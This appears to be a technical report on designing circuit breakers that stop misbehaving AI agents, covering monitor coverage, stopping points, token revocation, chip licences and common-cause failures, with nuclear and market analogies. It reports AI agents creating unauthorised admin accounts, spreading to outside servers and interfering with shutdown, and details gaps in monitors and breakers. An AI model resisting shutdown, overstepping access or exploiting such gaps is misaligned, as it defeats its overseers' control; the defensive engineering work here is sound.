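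The newer figures, from August, show how much activity the monitors cover. According to the blog ai.rud.is, one monitor covers 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of everything else. At 0.2%, a run of 100 steps has about an 18% chance of being sampled at least once. The blog also reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's decision to raise its misalignment risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at the 0.2% rate.

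Gaps in coverage may also explain a serious failure to notice an incident at Anthropic. Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, nobody noticed the April 2026 incident for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts only on July 23, after OpenAI had reported a similar failure. The monitoring that Anthropic described in April did not cover most evaluations, so its accuracy elsewhere would not have helped. OpenAI's monitoring had much the same gap in July.

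Most of this monitoring is also *offline*, meaning it examines actions after the agent has taken them. That is enough to catch sabotage that someone can still reverse. GovAI also wants companies to report the time between an attack and its detection. A builder needs that number before using such a monitor in a breaker, because the delay uses up part of the time budget.

### When to wait for a person

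The breaker should trip automatically when there is too little time for a person to decide, when the signal is unmistakable, or when the stop is narrow and easy to undo. A forbidden connection during a test usually meets all three conditions. A person should confirm the trip if it would cut off many users, the evidence is ambiguous, and there is time to review it.

The breaker can often pause a run before a person reviews it. TechTarget describes a "session quarantine", which suspends one task without crashing the agent and lets staff resume it later. The reviewer then decides whether to restart a stopped task that looks harmless, which is much more comfortable than deciding whether to halt one that may be doing damage.

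People who see too many alarms stop reading them carefully. Before Anthropic's coding agent runs a command that isn't on a user's approved list, it usually has to ask the user. Anthropic reported in February that users' review of these requests appeared weak, probably because nearly every command is harmless and users become less cautious. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes automatically. Requests for confirmation should therefore be rare, and anyone who clears an alarm should have to write down what they checked.

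If the person doesn't answer, the system should stop. They may be asleep, or the page may have gone to someone who has left the company. The agents may have disrupted the paging service, or the person may be studying the evidence and unable to decide. None of these is a reason to believe the run is safe, and the last two suggest it may be more dangerous than usual. Stopping by mistake also does less harm than continuing by mistake. An unnecessary pause delays the evaluation by a few hours, but agents that should have been stopped can get into another company's servers.

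OpenAI's 30-minute rule follows this logic but relies on staff to pause the run. A timer that stops the run unless someone cancels it would be more dependable. Where an abrupt stop would be dangerous, the timer should switch to the fallback instead.

### How stock-market thresholds changed behaviour

Stock exchanges have long used automatic breakers that halt a whole market. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below its previous close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% breaker tripped four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed each time, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of those days.

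China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Falling prices triggered both halts on the first day, January 4, and again on January 7, within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening.

Many observers blamed the thresholds, which were only two percentage points apart, compared with gaps of six and seven points in the American system. After the first halt, a further fall of two points would close the market, so investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell immediately. Their selling pushed prices towards the second threshold, which economists call a magnet effect. It's hard to know how much of the fall this caused, because investors were already worried about China's economy and currency. Still, the thresholds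 were too close together for a halt to have much chance of calming investors.

People who run AI agents adapt to thresholds. An engineer whose work keeps tripping a limit may split one large run into several small ones. A model may also adapt during training if tripping the breaker reduces its reward. This is mostly harmless with a spending cap, since an agent that keeps its spending below $500 is doing what the cap is meant to achieve. But a classifier's score is only an indirect sign of danger, so training could teach the model to lower the score without behaving more safely.

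Developers should keep a breaker's classifier scores out of the training reward, and its thresholds out of anything the agents can read. Anthropic similarly removes details of its monitors' weaknesses from public reports, partly to keep them out of future training data.

### Graduated levels and rules for resetting

A breaker for a company's internal agents could have four levels. The signals and numbers here are examples. A developer would adjust them after running the detectors on normal work for a few weeks without letting the detectors stop anything.

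| Level | Signal | Automatic action | Who or what resets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One classifier flag, or an unusually high rate of requests | Slow the run and send it to a second check | Software, once the second check clears the run and the rate has fallen |
| 2 | Two of three detectors agree, or a heartbeat is missing | Pause the run | The engineer on duty, with a written reason |
| 3 | A forbidden connection, or three paused runs from one project within an hour | Stop the whole project and revoke its agents' credentials | Someone outside the project, after staff have found the cause |
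| 4 | Level 3 signals in two projects, or any sign of interference with the breaker | Stop every copy of the model | Two named executives, after a test of the breaker itself |

The gaps between levels should be wide enough for each action to take effect before the next level trips, which they weren't in China's breaker. The system should also be able to skip to a higher level, because an agent that has already reached an outside machine shouldn't first spend ten minutes in a slower mode.

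Market halts end on a timer, which works because traders can use the time to gather information and reconsider. An agent does not benefit from a pause in this way, and if its fault is still there after 15 minutes, it will resume with the same fault. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends breakers designed for quick reset after accidents, such as several automated systems competing for the same resources. If an AI system is working against its operators, he recommends keeping the restrictions until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because lifting them earlier restores the conditions that existed before.

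Gruetzemacher is writing about national and global emergencies, but the distinction is also useful within one company. However, staff seldom know which kind of incident they have when the breaker trips. OpenAI's responders treated the events of early July as a server compromise, and the evaluations resumed within days. Above level 1, it is safer to assume that the agents caused the problem deliberately until the evidence shows otherwise.

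A few more rules keep resets from becoming routine. The threshold for releasing a restriction should be lower than the one that imposed it. For example, if the breaker slows an agent at 100 requests a minute, it could wait until the rate has stayed below 60 for ten minutes before restoring full speed. Otherwise the agent may go in and out of the restriction repeatedly. A third trip from the same cause within a week should count as a trip at the next level up, so that someone more senior has to look at it. Nobody should raise a threshold to end a stop. If a limit is too strict, the developer can change it the following week, after checking which earlier trips the new limit would have missed.

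## Choosing where the breaker acts

Once a signal has tripped the breaker, the breaker can cut off the agent's own program, the chips that run the model, or any of several levels in between. Feldgoise and colleagues give a rough map of these levels. The speeds in the table are estimates for a command that staff have prepared in advance, and they exclude the time needed to detect the danger and decide to stop.

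| Stopping point | Who controls it | Rough speed | What keeps running | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process: end or pause the agent's program | Whoever runs the agent | Seconds to half a minute | Replacement copies, sub-agents, scheduled jobs | Usually nobody |
| Credentials and tools: disable the agent's keys and accounts | The services that issued them | Seconds to 12 hours | The program, open sessions, work that needs no login | Any program that shares the credentials |
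| Gateway: refuse the agent's requests to the model | The model's developer or host | Seconds to a few minutes | Commands already issued, scripts the agent wrote | One user or every customer, depending on the block |
| Network: block the agent's connections | Whoever runs the agent, or the cloud provider | Under a second to minutes | Work inside the machine, programs started elsewhere | Everything behind the same firewall |
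| Cluster: shut down a group of servers | Whoever runs the agent, or the cloud provider | Minutes | Other clusters and regions | All other work on those servers |
| Power: cut the supply | The data centre's operator | Seconds, once someone is at the switch | Copies at other sites | Everyone who uses the building's servers |
| Chip: let its operating licence expire | Whoever signs the licences | Days, in one detailed design | Chips without the feature | All work on those chips |

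The gateway is the service that receives requests for the model and passes them to the inference servers. A breaker there can block one agent without disconnecting other customers, whereas shutting down the servers would disconnect everyone. However, a blocked agent that has an account with another model provider could switch to that provider.

Some companies sell breakers that act in the middle of this range. According to Axios, Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This is plausible for services that check for the order before they respond, but a service that accepts the agent's password directly would still let the agent in.

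A network block is often the best broad stop, because it also covers agents nobody has identified. It can also be fast. SMARTmania's *Šéf Nvidie by zavřel kohoutek zákazníkům s nebezpečnou AI* reports Nvidia's claim that Sentry, a monitor running on its BlueField-4 networking chips, can isolate an agent within milliseconds of it leaving its permitted bounds. It's unclear whether that figure includes the time to recognise the violation. Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the stop command also has to close existing ones.

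Batteries and generators take over when the grid supply fails, so to shut off the servers, the operator has to cut the power between those backups and the servers. Cutting the power erases the memory that investigators need and may shut down the breaker's own monitors. A company that rents its servers has no access to the power switch.

### Why a killed agent comes back

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, tries to keep a set number of copies running. If that number is 20 agents and an operator kills one, Kubernetes starts another, often within seconds. The new agent may resume the same task, because many task queues delete a job only after a worker reports finishing it. If the worker dies first, the queue gives the job to another worker.

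Cloud services can similarly replace a virtual machine that someone has shut down. Many companies also keep their target settings in a central file, and a tool corrects any server that departs from it, so an operator who sets the target to zero on the servers may find it back at 20 a few minutes later.

This is why a stop should begin by blocking new starts. The stop command should freeze the queue, change the target in the central file and suspend scheduled jobs before it ends the running agents. It should also shorten the grace period, because Kubernetes by default gives a program 30 seconds to finish before ending it by force, and an agent can do a lot in that time.

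### Why a revoked credential may still work

When an agent logs in to a service, the service often exchanges the agent's key for a *token*, a temporary pass. Many services check only the token's digital signature and expiry time, because checking with the issuer on every request would slow them down. Disabling the key stops the agent from getting new tokens, but any token it already has keeps working until it expires.

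On Amazon's cloud, for example, a common type of temporary session lasts an hour by default, and administrators can allow up to 12 hours. An hour-long token could outlast the whole 26-minute budget for stopping agents from sharing credentials. Reducing the lifetime to five minutes limits the delay to five minutes, but agents must then renew their tokens at least 12 times an hour, and they lose access whenever the token service is down for more than five minutes. For most agents this is a good trade, because a prolonged outage then stops them.

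Amazon also lets an administrator reject every session that began before a chosen time, which is much quicker than waiting for tokens to expire. A stop command should use such a feature wherever a service offers one. Remote logins and database connections typically require the password only at the start, so someone has to close the open sessions after changing it.

Revocation also depends on knowing which credentials the agent has. A list of the keys the company issued would have missed the 22 administrator accounts OpenAI's agents created in July. Revoking credentials is therefore a weak choice as the only way to stop an agent, though any serious circuit breaker should include it.

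### Operating licences for chips

A breaker built into the chips could work on servers that the developer doesn't control. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed that data-centre AI chips should run only with an operating licence. The chip's manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and a security module on the chip would stop the chip from operating once the licence expired.

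The most detailed design is by Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It puts thousands of small security circuits on each chip, each controlling some essential part of the chip's work. Every circuit follows the same steps:

1. It generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
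3. The circuit checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip it controls.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie makes expiry the trigger because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. The large number of circuits makes tampering hard, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, only 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip.

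This design is slow as a circuit breaker. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network fault doesn't disable legitimate chips before anyone can repair it. With a three-day licence, a chip that renewed just before the authority stopped renewals could run at full use for three more days, several times longer than the July agents needed to take over Hugging Face clusters. Because the allowance falls with each operation rather than each hour, a lightly used chip would last even longer. This is a drawback because a lightly used copy is also the kind that OpenAI took longest to find.

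Shorter licences would bring back the problem Petrie is trying to avoid. If licences lasted an hour, a two-hour failure at the licensing authority would stop every chip that depended on it. Licences are better suited to stolen or smuggled chips, which are still worth stopping even if it takes a few days.

### What current chips support

Many of the parts needed for an on-chip breaker already exist. CNAS notes that iPhones use on-chip security to block unauthorised apps, and that Google uses it to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The H100 has secret keys built in at manufacture, checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, and can prove to a remote party what software it is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds a commercial precedent from Intel, which sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.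 It also describes a RAND proposal to reduce a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expires.

Ansari rates off-switches built into AI chips as technically plausible, but no working prototypes exist. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough, and Ansari cites an estimate of four more years for the chips to become widespread. On these estimates, if the work started now, the chips would be widespread between 2032 and the end of 2034. CNAS suggested that firmware (a chip's built-in software) could provide an early version sooner, but Petrie warns that such versions could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks.

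Nvidia has taken a more limited approach. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes optional software that uses the delay in a chip's communication with Nvidia's servers to estimate the chip's location. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets operators verify the identity and location of their chips. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and can't switch them off.

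### The objections to a switch in the chip

Nvidia opposes any remote switch, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in one would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (covered in Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, August 2025). Its chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so hackers who gained control of the switch could do a lot of harm. Nvidia compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws.

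Part of Nvidia's argument doesn't apply to what CNAS proposed. Nvidia objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge, but a buyer would know about an operating licence, and CNAS would put licences mainly on data-centre chips. A later CNAS paper (2024) notes that hardware controls can be desirable or undesirable, and gives the security module in iPhones as an example of one that protects the phone's owner.

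The objection about single points of failure is harder to answer. Petrie's use of many circuits removes the single point of failure on the chip, but the licensing keys are still one. Petrie says that a thief with the keys could license any chip, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. He suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches and requiring several parties to sign. Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but makes it easier for one party to block everyone's renewals.

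Security engineers also doubt that the hardware would resist a determined owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering as an open problem and notes that attackers may include states. Ansari points out that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive programs. He considers tamper-evident chips, which reveal interference to an inspector, a more realistic goal than tamper-proof ones. Such chips could support an international agreement, but evidence of tampering doesn't stop an AI system that is already running.

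Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disablement is political, because many governments would refuse to depend on chips that another country could switch off. They have little precedent to judge by. *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026) finds no widely documented case of a major chip maker admitting that it had remotely disabled chips over export controls.

American lawmakers have so far avoided the question. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where advanced chips are, but Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out that the Act would only locate diverted chips, not disable them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed agreed in early December to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

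The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that it forbids kill switches. The clause cited only bars reading the bill as requiring them, so a manufacturer could still add one. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its operating licence before connecting.

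A developer preparing a release in late 2026 therefore can't rely on the chip to stop its own agents. Even if Foster's bill passed quickly, the developer would still need another way to stop them within minutes.

### Copies the developer can't reach

Gateways, firewalls and credentials work only where someone is willing to operate them. Three kinds of copies are partly or wholly out of a developer's reach:

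- **Openly released weights.** Anyone who has downloaded the file can run it and pass it on. The developer can remove the original download, which does nothing to existing copies.
- **Copies run by customers or other providers.** The developer can write a duty to stop into the contract and rehearse it, but the other company has to carry it out.
- **Stolen weights.** The developer may not know who has them or where they are running.

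A developer can still influence all three before release. If it keeps the weights and sells access through its own gateway, it can still stop the model. If it publishes the weights, it permanently loses that ability, so whoever approves the breaker should also approve any decision to publish. Researchers have also proposed models that run only on particular hardware, which would make stolen weights harder to use. Peter Barnett and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, rate that idea at low readiness in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. By their definition, this means it lacks even functional prototypes.

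They also consider what authorities could do about a rogue AI that is already running. The first step is to find the hardware, for instance by tracing the system's internet address. To limit its spread, cloud companies, financial services and online job sites could check their customers' identities. Defenders could find and fix the weaknesses it might use to enter other computers, and authorities could run publicity campaigns to discourage people from cooperating with it.

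If the search leads to a few data centres, the rest is "relatively technically straightforward" because the operators can shut them down, though this still takes cooperation. Ansari notes that cloud providers already suspend customers routinely, but that customers can move to less regulated countries and that providers have no control over servers a company owns itself.

Shutdown is no longer technically simple once copies of an AI system run outside data centres, on personal computers or on a *botnet*, a network of hijacked machines. Barnett and his colleagues are unsure whether it would then be feasible at all. The last resorts they suggest researching include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and extensive cyberattacks. A blackout would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps, and would not stop copies in regions that still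 had power.

Chip licences would be of limited help against a stolen model. Petrie designed his switches mainly to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, but a thief may need only a few servers to run the model. Licences on data-centre chips would also not cover personal computers. Finally, Barnett and his colleagues suggest putting circuit breakers on the systems that an AI could damage, such as stock markets, power grids and supply chains. These can limit the harm even when nobody can find the stolen copy.

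### A coding agent in two cloud regions

Suppose a company runs 300 coding agents on rented servers, 200 in one cloud region and 100 in another. (A *region* is a group of data centres that the provider runs largely separately from its others.) The agents edit the company's code, run commands and use the internet. The model runs on its developer's servers, and the agents reach it through the developer's gateway. The dangerous event is an agent sending passwords to an unknown machine. Once the breaker decides to stop the agents, its commands must be sent and take effect within 12 minutes, as in the earlier time budget.

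The breaker should act first at the network. The company puts the agents on their own section of the network, and the breaker blocks all traffic leaving that section in both regions and closes existing connections. One rule in each region covers every agent, including any replacements that Kubernetes starts. The block also cuts the agents off from the model, so they can't plan another step, and it leaves their memory intact for investigators. The disruption is modest because the company's engineers can write code themselves for a few hours.

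The breaker has to cut internet access in both regions, even if the alarm concerns only one. Otherwise the company's recovery software may treat the disconnected region as broken and move its 200 agents' tasks to the other region, where internet access is still open.

The second stopping point should be the model developer's gateway, where the breaker disables the agents' keys if either region hasn't confirmed the network block within one minute. A single command covers both regions, and it runs on another company's equipment, so a fault in the cloud provider's control plane is less likely to make both stops fail. If the change takes three minutes to reach every gateway server and responses in progress take one more to finish, the agents lose access to the model within five minutes, including the one-minute wait, which leaves seven in reserve. The company should measure these times before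 release, because the developer may be slower to disable a key than its documentation suggests.

The other options are worse choices for a second stopping point. Shutting down the cluster and killing the processes both rely on the same control plane as the firewall rule, and killing the processes also destroys evidence. Revoking credentials could take an hour to work if the tokens last that long. The breaker should still start revoking credentials immediately, because neither a firewall nor a gateway can invalidate a password that an agent has already sent to someone else.

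If the firewall fails in one region and the gateway works, the agents there can't plan anything new, but a script that one of them started earlier can go on uploading files. The breaker should therefore keep retrying the firewall after the gateway has cut off the model, and shut down that region's servers if the block still hasn't taken effect after another two minutes.

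## Keeping the breaker independent of what it stops

The coding-agent company's two stops, the network block and the model developer's gateway, run on different companies' equipment, but one fault could still disable both. If the breaker sends both commands from one account that logs in through the company's ordinary login service, an agent that takes over that service can lock the breaker out of both stops.

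Independence means that no single fault, attack or person can disable both the system's normal safeguards and the breaker. If there are two breakers, it also means that no single fault, attack or person can disable both of them. No company achieves this fully, because any two of its protections share at least a chief executive. An auditor therefore has to find out what they share and how likely it is to fail.

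### Eight things to keep separate

| What to separate | How sharing it can defeat the breaker | What an auditor can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One bad update crashes both the agents' safeguards and the breaker | If today's update breaks every program that uses it, does the breaker still run? |
| Machines | Agents overload or take over the server that hosts the breaker | Can any agent run code on the breaker's machine, or on the machine underneath it? |
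| Network | The stop command has to cross a network that the agents have jammed | With the main network down, how does the stop command arrive? |
| Identity and credentials | The breaker and the engineers can't log in | Does the breaker still work when the company's login service is down, or when an intruder controls it? |
| Power | The monitor loses power while agents in another building keep theirs | If the monitor's building goes dark, do the agents elsewhere stop? |
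| Suppliers | One cloud provider hosts the agents, the firewall and the breaker | If that provider's control plane fails, which stop still works? |
| Staff | Only one engineer knows how to use the breaker | Can someone who didn't build the breaker trip it tonight from the written instructions? |
| Authority | The head of a project controls both its safeguards and its stop | Who can stop this run if its leader objects? |

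The auditor should ask staff to demonstrate that their answers are correct, because an engineer who says the breaker has its own network route may be describing a setup that has since changed.

It is easy to overlook a shared login service. The cloud console, password store, remote-access tool and paging service may all depend on the same one, so a company with five ways to stop its agents can lose all five at once if that service fails. An emergency account that bypasses the login service solves most of this problem. The company can keep the account's credentials on hardware keys in a safe and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses them.

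The Code of Federal Regulations requires US nuclear reactors to have two physically independent circuits from the grid, and on-site power supplies that still work after any single failure. A developer can often manage with less, because an AI breaker can be fail-safe. If the monitor loses power, its heartbeat signal stops, which makes the agents stop too.

Even the best breaker is useless if nobody has the authority to operate it. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, incidents of informational and economic harm mostly lacked someone with the legal or institutional authority to order it, while incidents involving AI agents mostly lacked the technical means.

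Independence also wears away over time. For example, an administrator might move the emergency account to the company login for convenience. OpenAI warns that seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a security gap. The auditor should repeat the eight questions after any major change to the network or the login system.

### Stops that need the agent's cooperation

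A breaker that works only if the agent obeys it isn't independent of the agent. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine told to fetch coffee. The machine will fail if someone switches it off first, so a sufficiently intelligent machine has a reason to disable its off switch. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. In experiments, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

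A breaker that relies on the model obeying a stop message can also fail because the model misreads the message or loses track of it during a long task, or because a criminal running a stolen copy has instructed it to ignore such messages. Cutting the network connection works in the first two cases whatever the model does.

Two recent proposals rely on the system's response. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests whether a website can stop a harmful agent by showing it a message. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests and places a stop signal on the second page each agent visits. The paper compares four kinds of signal.

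The best kind of signal halted 47% of the agents that hadn't already refused the task, on average across models and set-ups. In the most favourable combination, it halted 98%. When agents were told to ignore such signals, the figure fell to 16%. As a circuit breaker, the best kind of signal would fail on 53% of demands, over five times the highest failure rate that SIL 1 allows. Even in the most favourable combination, it would miss about one demand in 50, four times the 0.005 target in the earlier example.

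These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent read the page. Some agents would never visit it, or would cut the message off. The signals also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. On 250 harmless tasks, the success rate fell from 79% to 22% with the best signal, and to below 2% with two of the others. Lee and colleagues ran this test on only one model, but blocking harmless tasks is a serious problem for any website that wants legitimate agents as customers.

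Asking an agent to stop may still be worth trying for a website owner, whose only other option with a stranger's agent is to refuse its connection. A developer doesn't need to ask its own agents, because it can stop them directly.

Conitzer takes the opposite approach and considers giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down. The system would sit inside two nested sandboxes, with an off switch between them. The inner sandbox would be deliberately weak, so that any system with a dangerous ability could break out and press the switch. A less capable system could not reach the switch, so it would do useful work as its second-best option.

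This would turn the usual conflict over the off switch into an advantage, but only under four assumptions:

- Every dangerous level of ability comes after a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system at that lower level before they build a more dangerous one.
- The system presses the switch immediately, without first doing anything else.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

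Each of these could easily fail. A system might create other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or delay while it prepares a more reliable plan. People might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and carrying on. A system might also work for years before finding the switch, and by then many services could depend on that system. Conitzer acknowledges these difficulties and warns that the idea should not give anyone false confidence.

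He suggests using it on top of other methods, and that seems to be the most it could offer for now. The same goes for training a model to accept shutdown. Such training could mean the breaker is needed less often, but whoever approves the breaker should assume the training has failed.

### How shared failures add up

Reliability engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event disables several supposedly separate protections. The beta-factor method is a simple way to estimate the effect of these failures. For a pair of breakers, *beta* (β) is the fraction of each breaker's failures that also disable the other.

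Suppose a company has two breakers, either of which can stop the agents. Each develops 0.1 hidden failures a year, and staff test both on the same day once a year. One breaker alone has a probability of failure on demand of 0.05, as calculated earlier.

If the two fail independently, the chance that a given breaker has failed grows steadily from zero just after a test to about 0.1 just before the next one. The chance that both have failed is the square of this, and its average over the year is 0.1² ÷ 3, or 0.0033. (Simply squaring 0.05 gives 0.0025, which is too low because both breakers are least reliable at the same time of year.)

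Shared failures add a second term, which behaves like the failures of a single breaker:

**average probability that both fail = ((1 − β) × failures per year × years between tests)² ÷ 3 + β × failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2**

With 10% of failures shared, the first term is 0.09² ÷ 3 = 0.0027 and the second is 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005. The total is 0.0077.

| Failures that disable both breakers | Average probability that both fail | Demands missed |
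|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0033 | 1 in 300 |
| 5% | 0.0055 | 1 in 180 |
| 10% | 0.0077 | 1 in 130 |
| 20% | 0.0121 | 1 in 80 |
| All | 0.05 | 1 in 20 |

The two breakers together meet the target of 0.005 if their failures are fully independent, but miss it if 10% of those failures are shared. To meet the target, the shared fraction would have to stay below about 4%. At 10%, shared failures alone account for the whole 0.005, so a third breaker with the same weakness would hardly help.

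Staggering the test dates helps more. Suppose staff test one breaker in January and the other in July, and check both whenever either fails its test. A shared fault then stays hidden for three months on average instead of six. The probability that both fail drops to about 0.0042, which meets the target without adding scheduled tests.

Beta, the fraction of a breaker's failures that also disable the other breaker, is hard to estimate for AI systems. For industrial sensors and valves, IEC 61508 provides a checklist that typically gives a figure between 1% and 10%, but AI breakers have no comparable record. Two breakers that run on the same cloud and use the same login probably share far more causes of failure than two valves do. Beta also accounts only for accidental failures, and if an agent uses administrator rights to disable both breakers, the effective figure is 100%.

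### Salem, 1983: two breakers, one fault

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey showed how closely two breakers' failures can be linked. Electrical power holds a reactor's control rods above the core, and cutting it lets them drop in and stop the reaction. Salem's first reactor had two breakers in series on this power supply, so opening either one would cut the power.

On February 22, 1983, a low water level in a steam generator triggered an automatic shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, operators tripped the reactor manually about three seconds later because they had seen the water level falling. On February 25, both breakers failed again, and operators tripped the reactor manually after 25 seconds. The reactor was at 20% power or less each time, and it shut down safely.

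Each breaker had an undervoltage trip attachment, a small part that was supposed to open the breaker when its electrical signal disappeared. This was a fail-safe design, but it relied on a mechanical latch, and the latches in both breakers stuck. The manual trip worked because it also operated a second coil, which opened the breaker when it received power. The automatic system had no connection to that coil.

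*Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983) recounts that the plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. After a breaker failed at Salem's other reactor in January, workers cleaned and lubricated the attachments on the first reactor's breakers. They did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations, and the work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety. NRC inspectors listed corrosion from improper lubrication that January among several possible causes of the later failures. The repair may therefore have contributed to the failure it was meant to prevent, and workers had done the same work on both breakers. Both had worked on February 20, two days before the first failure.

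AI developers should stagger changes to their breakers as well as tests. A developer can update one breaker, run an end-to-end test, and wait several days before updating the other. Anyone changing a stop script should also follow the procedure for safety equipment, even if the change looks like routine maintenance.

Nobody noticed the first failure at the time, because the manual trip had worked. Plant staff discovered it on February 26, when they re-examined a computer printout of the events in response to NRC inquiries. In a 1983 letter to reactor operators, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, the NRC asked for a review after every unscheduled shutdown to establish, before restart, what had caused it and how the safety equipment had responded. An AI developer should do the same after every stop and find out which mechanism stopped the agents, because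 if a person did it before the automatic breaker could, the breaker may be broken.

The NRC's risk model puts the chance that one of Salem's breakers fails at 0.0015. If the first has failed, the chance that the second fails too is 0.19. Both therefore fail on 0.0015 × 0.19 = 0.00028 of demands, or about one in 3,500. Treating the breakers as independent would give 0.0015 × 0.0015, or about one in 440,000, which would make the pair look over 100 times more reliable than it was.

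### The rule on diverse equipment

In its 1983 letter, the NRC told plants with this kind of breaker to make the second coil act automatically. In 1984, it issued a broader rule, 10 CFR 50.62, on shutdown signals that fail to stop a reactor. Minogue (1983) reports in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* that the Salem task force had helped develop the proposal.

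The eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* requires equipment that is both independent and *diverse*, meaning that it works in a different way. A fire might disable only one of two identical breakers in separate rooms, but a design fault would disable both.

Every pressurised-water reactor must have diverse equipment that limits the damage if the normal shutdown fails, by starting emergency cooling water and shutting off the turbine. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second, diverse system for dropping the control rods. The rule doesn't require that second system for Westinghouse reactors, including Salem's.

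The two systems must be separate from the sensor's output to the final device, so they may share sensors. A developer could copy most of this rule, but two AI breakers shouldn't share a monitor, for the same reason that voting detectors should use different evidence.

### Facebook's back-up route

On October 4, 2021, Facebook disconnected itself from the internet during routine maintenance. A command meant to assess capacity on its *backbone*, the network that links its data centres, shut the backbone down. Facebook had a tool for catching such mistakes, but the tool had a bug, according to Communications of the ACM.

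Facebook had a separate route for engineers to use when the main network was down, but both failed in the same outage (Facebook, 2021). The outage also took down the servers that translate names into network addresses, which broke many of the internal tools engineers would normally have used to investigate. The company had to send people to the data centres.

A developer whose agents have flooded the network could face the same problem. The emergency route should work without the company's name servers, login service or main internet provider, and staff should have the necessary numerical addresses on paper. Someone must also be able to get into the building. Data centres are deliberately hard to enter, and a door lock that checks badges over the failed network would make it even harder to get in.

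The outage also shows how fail-safe rules can misfire together. When a location lost contact with the backbone, Facebook's name servers there were programmed to treat this as a sign that they were unhealthy and stop advertising themselves to the internet. That makes sense when one location has a fault, because users can go to another. But every location lost the backbone at once, so all the name servers withdrew even though they still worked.

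If several breakers depend on one heartbeat service, a fault in that service can trip them all at once. That is acceptable for a group of test agents, but a product that hospitals use should have a separate heartbeat source for each region, so that a fault in one source stops only that region.

### The breaker as a target

An attack can also be a common cause of failure, because an attacker may target the safety system itself. According to US prosecutors, hackers reached the safety controllers of a refinery in 2017. CBS News reports that the refinery was in Saudi Arabia. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced charges in the case. One of the accused worked for a Russian state research institute. Fortune (2022) reports that the refinery handled sulphur, which can explode if the process is not properly controlled.

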